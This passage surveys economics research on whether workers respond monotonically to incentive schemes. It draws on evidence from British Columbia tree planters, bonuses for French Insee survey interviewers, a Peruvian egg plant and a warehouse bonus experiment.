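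Bhatt's application is theoretical. If two sets of choice data both pass the test, an analyst can sometimes infer which decision maker had better information. Other tests are more empirical. Quah, Lazzati and Shirai (2017), in *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity*, characterise the choices consistent with single crossing for an agent observed repeatedly. They also give versions for data on many different people and apply them to how spouses and regulation influence smoking. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games with monotone best responses*, extend the approach to games without assuming a formula for payoffs. These tests concern responses to other people or to rules, not to a principal's payments.

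### Evidence from workplaces

In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, tree planters in British Columbia worked under both fixed wages and piece rates, and were 20% more productive under piece rates. This average gain doesn't show which workers responded more. *Male-Female Productivity Differentials* uses data from a tree-planting firm in the same province to split productivity differences into ability and responsiveness to incentives, and finds that individuals respond differently. If responsiveness varies separately from ability, the workers may not fit a single ranking.

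A laboratory experiment, *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, gives a similar reason for caution. Participants chose between fixed and variable pay. More productive people tended to choose variable pay, as a one-dimensional model would predict, but participants' choices also depended on their willingness to take risks and how they rated their own ability relative to others.

*The provision of wage incentives* (D'Haultfœuille and Février, 2020) studies interviewers for Insee, the French statistics institute. Interviewers received about 4.7 euros for each household on their list and a bonus for each completed interview. In 2003, the bonus rose from 20.2 to 22.9 euros, and the response rate among families rose from 79.8% to 83.1%. D'Haultfœuille and Février assume that costs have the product form θC(y), where θ is the interviewer's type and y is the chance of completing an interview.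 An interviewer raises y until the marginal cost, θC′(y), equals the bonus.

Under this assumption, interviewers with a lower θ always aim for a higher response rate, so the interviewer at a given rank has the same type before and after the bonus changed. For example, the median interviewer's marginal cost C′(y) must have risen by a factor of 22.9/20.2 ≈ 1.13, the ratio of the bonuses. D'Haultfœuille and Février apply this reasoning to interviewers who worked under both bonuses to recover part of the cost function. They prove that with only one bonus, any increasing marginal cost function would fit the data.

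Insee lost at most an estimated 16% by using a simple linear bonus instead of the best contract, and not knowing the interviewers' types reduced what it could achieve by an estimated 22%. These estimates depend on monotone choice but do not test it, because the method compares the distributions of response rates without checking whether each interviewer kept the same rank.

A change of bonus at a Peruvian egg plant shows more directly how workers of different ability respond. Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco (2019), in *Inputs, Incentives, and Self-Selection at the Workplace*, use daily records of how much food workers gave their hens and how many eggs they collected. The firm paid a bonus for both until February 2012, when it switched to a bonus for eggs alone. The most productive workers then reduced their feeding effort more than the others did. This is consistent with the monotone-action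 property, which does not restrict who responds more to a change of scheme.

The same workers also became more likely than others to miss work without permission or to quit. If all workers had equal outside options, increasing differences would imply the reverse, because a stronger worker has more rent to lose by leaving. Better jobs elsewhere for productive workers would explain this, but the records do not include what those workers could have earned elsewhere.

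Workers may also differ in how well they understand a scheme. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports two field experiments in a warehouse with a bonus that rewarded slowing down, because working fast today raised the target for tomorrow. The model in the paper predicted that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5%, but the actual reductions were 0.1% and 1%. In online experiments with workers from the same warehouse, those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection responded more to this incentive.

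Differences in how agents understand a payment schedule complicate any test of increasing differences, because agents respond to the payments they think they face. If the workers who understood the warehouse scheme best were also the fastest, they would have the most reason to slow down, and an observer might wrongly conclude that their costs violate increasing differences.
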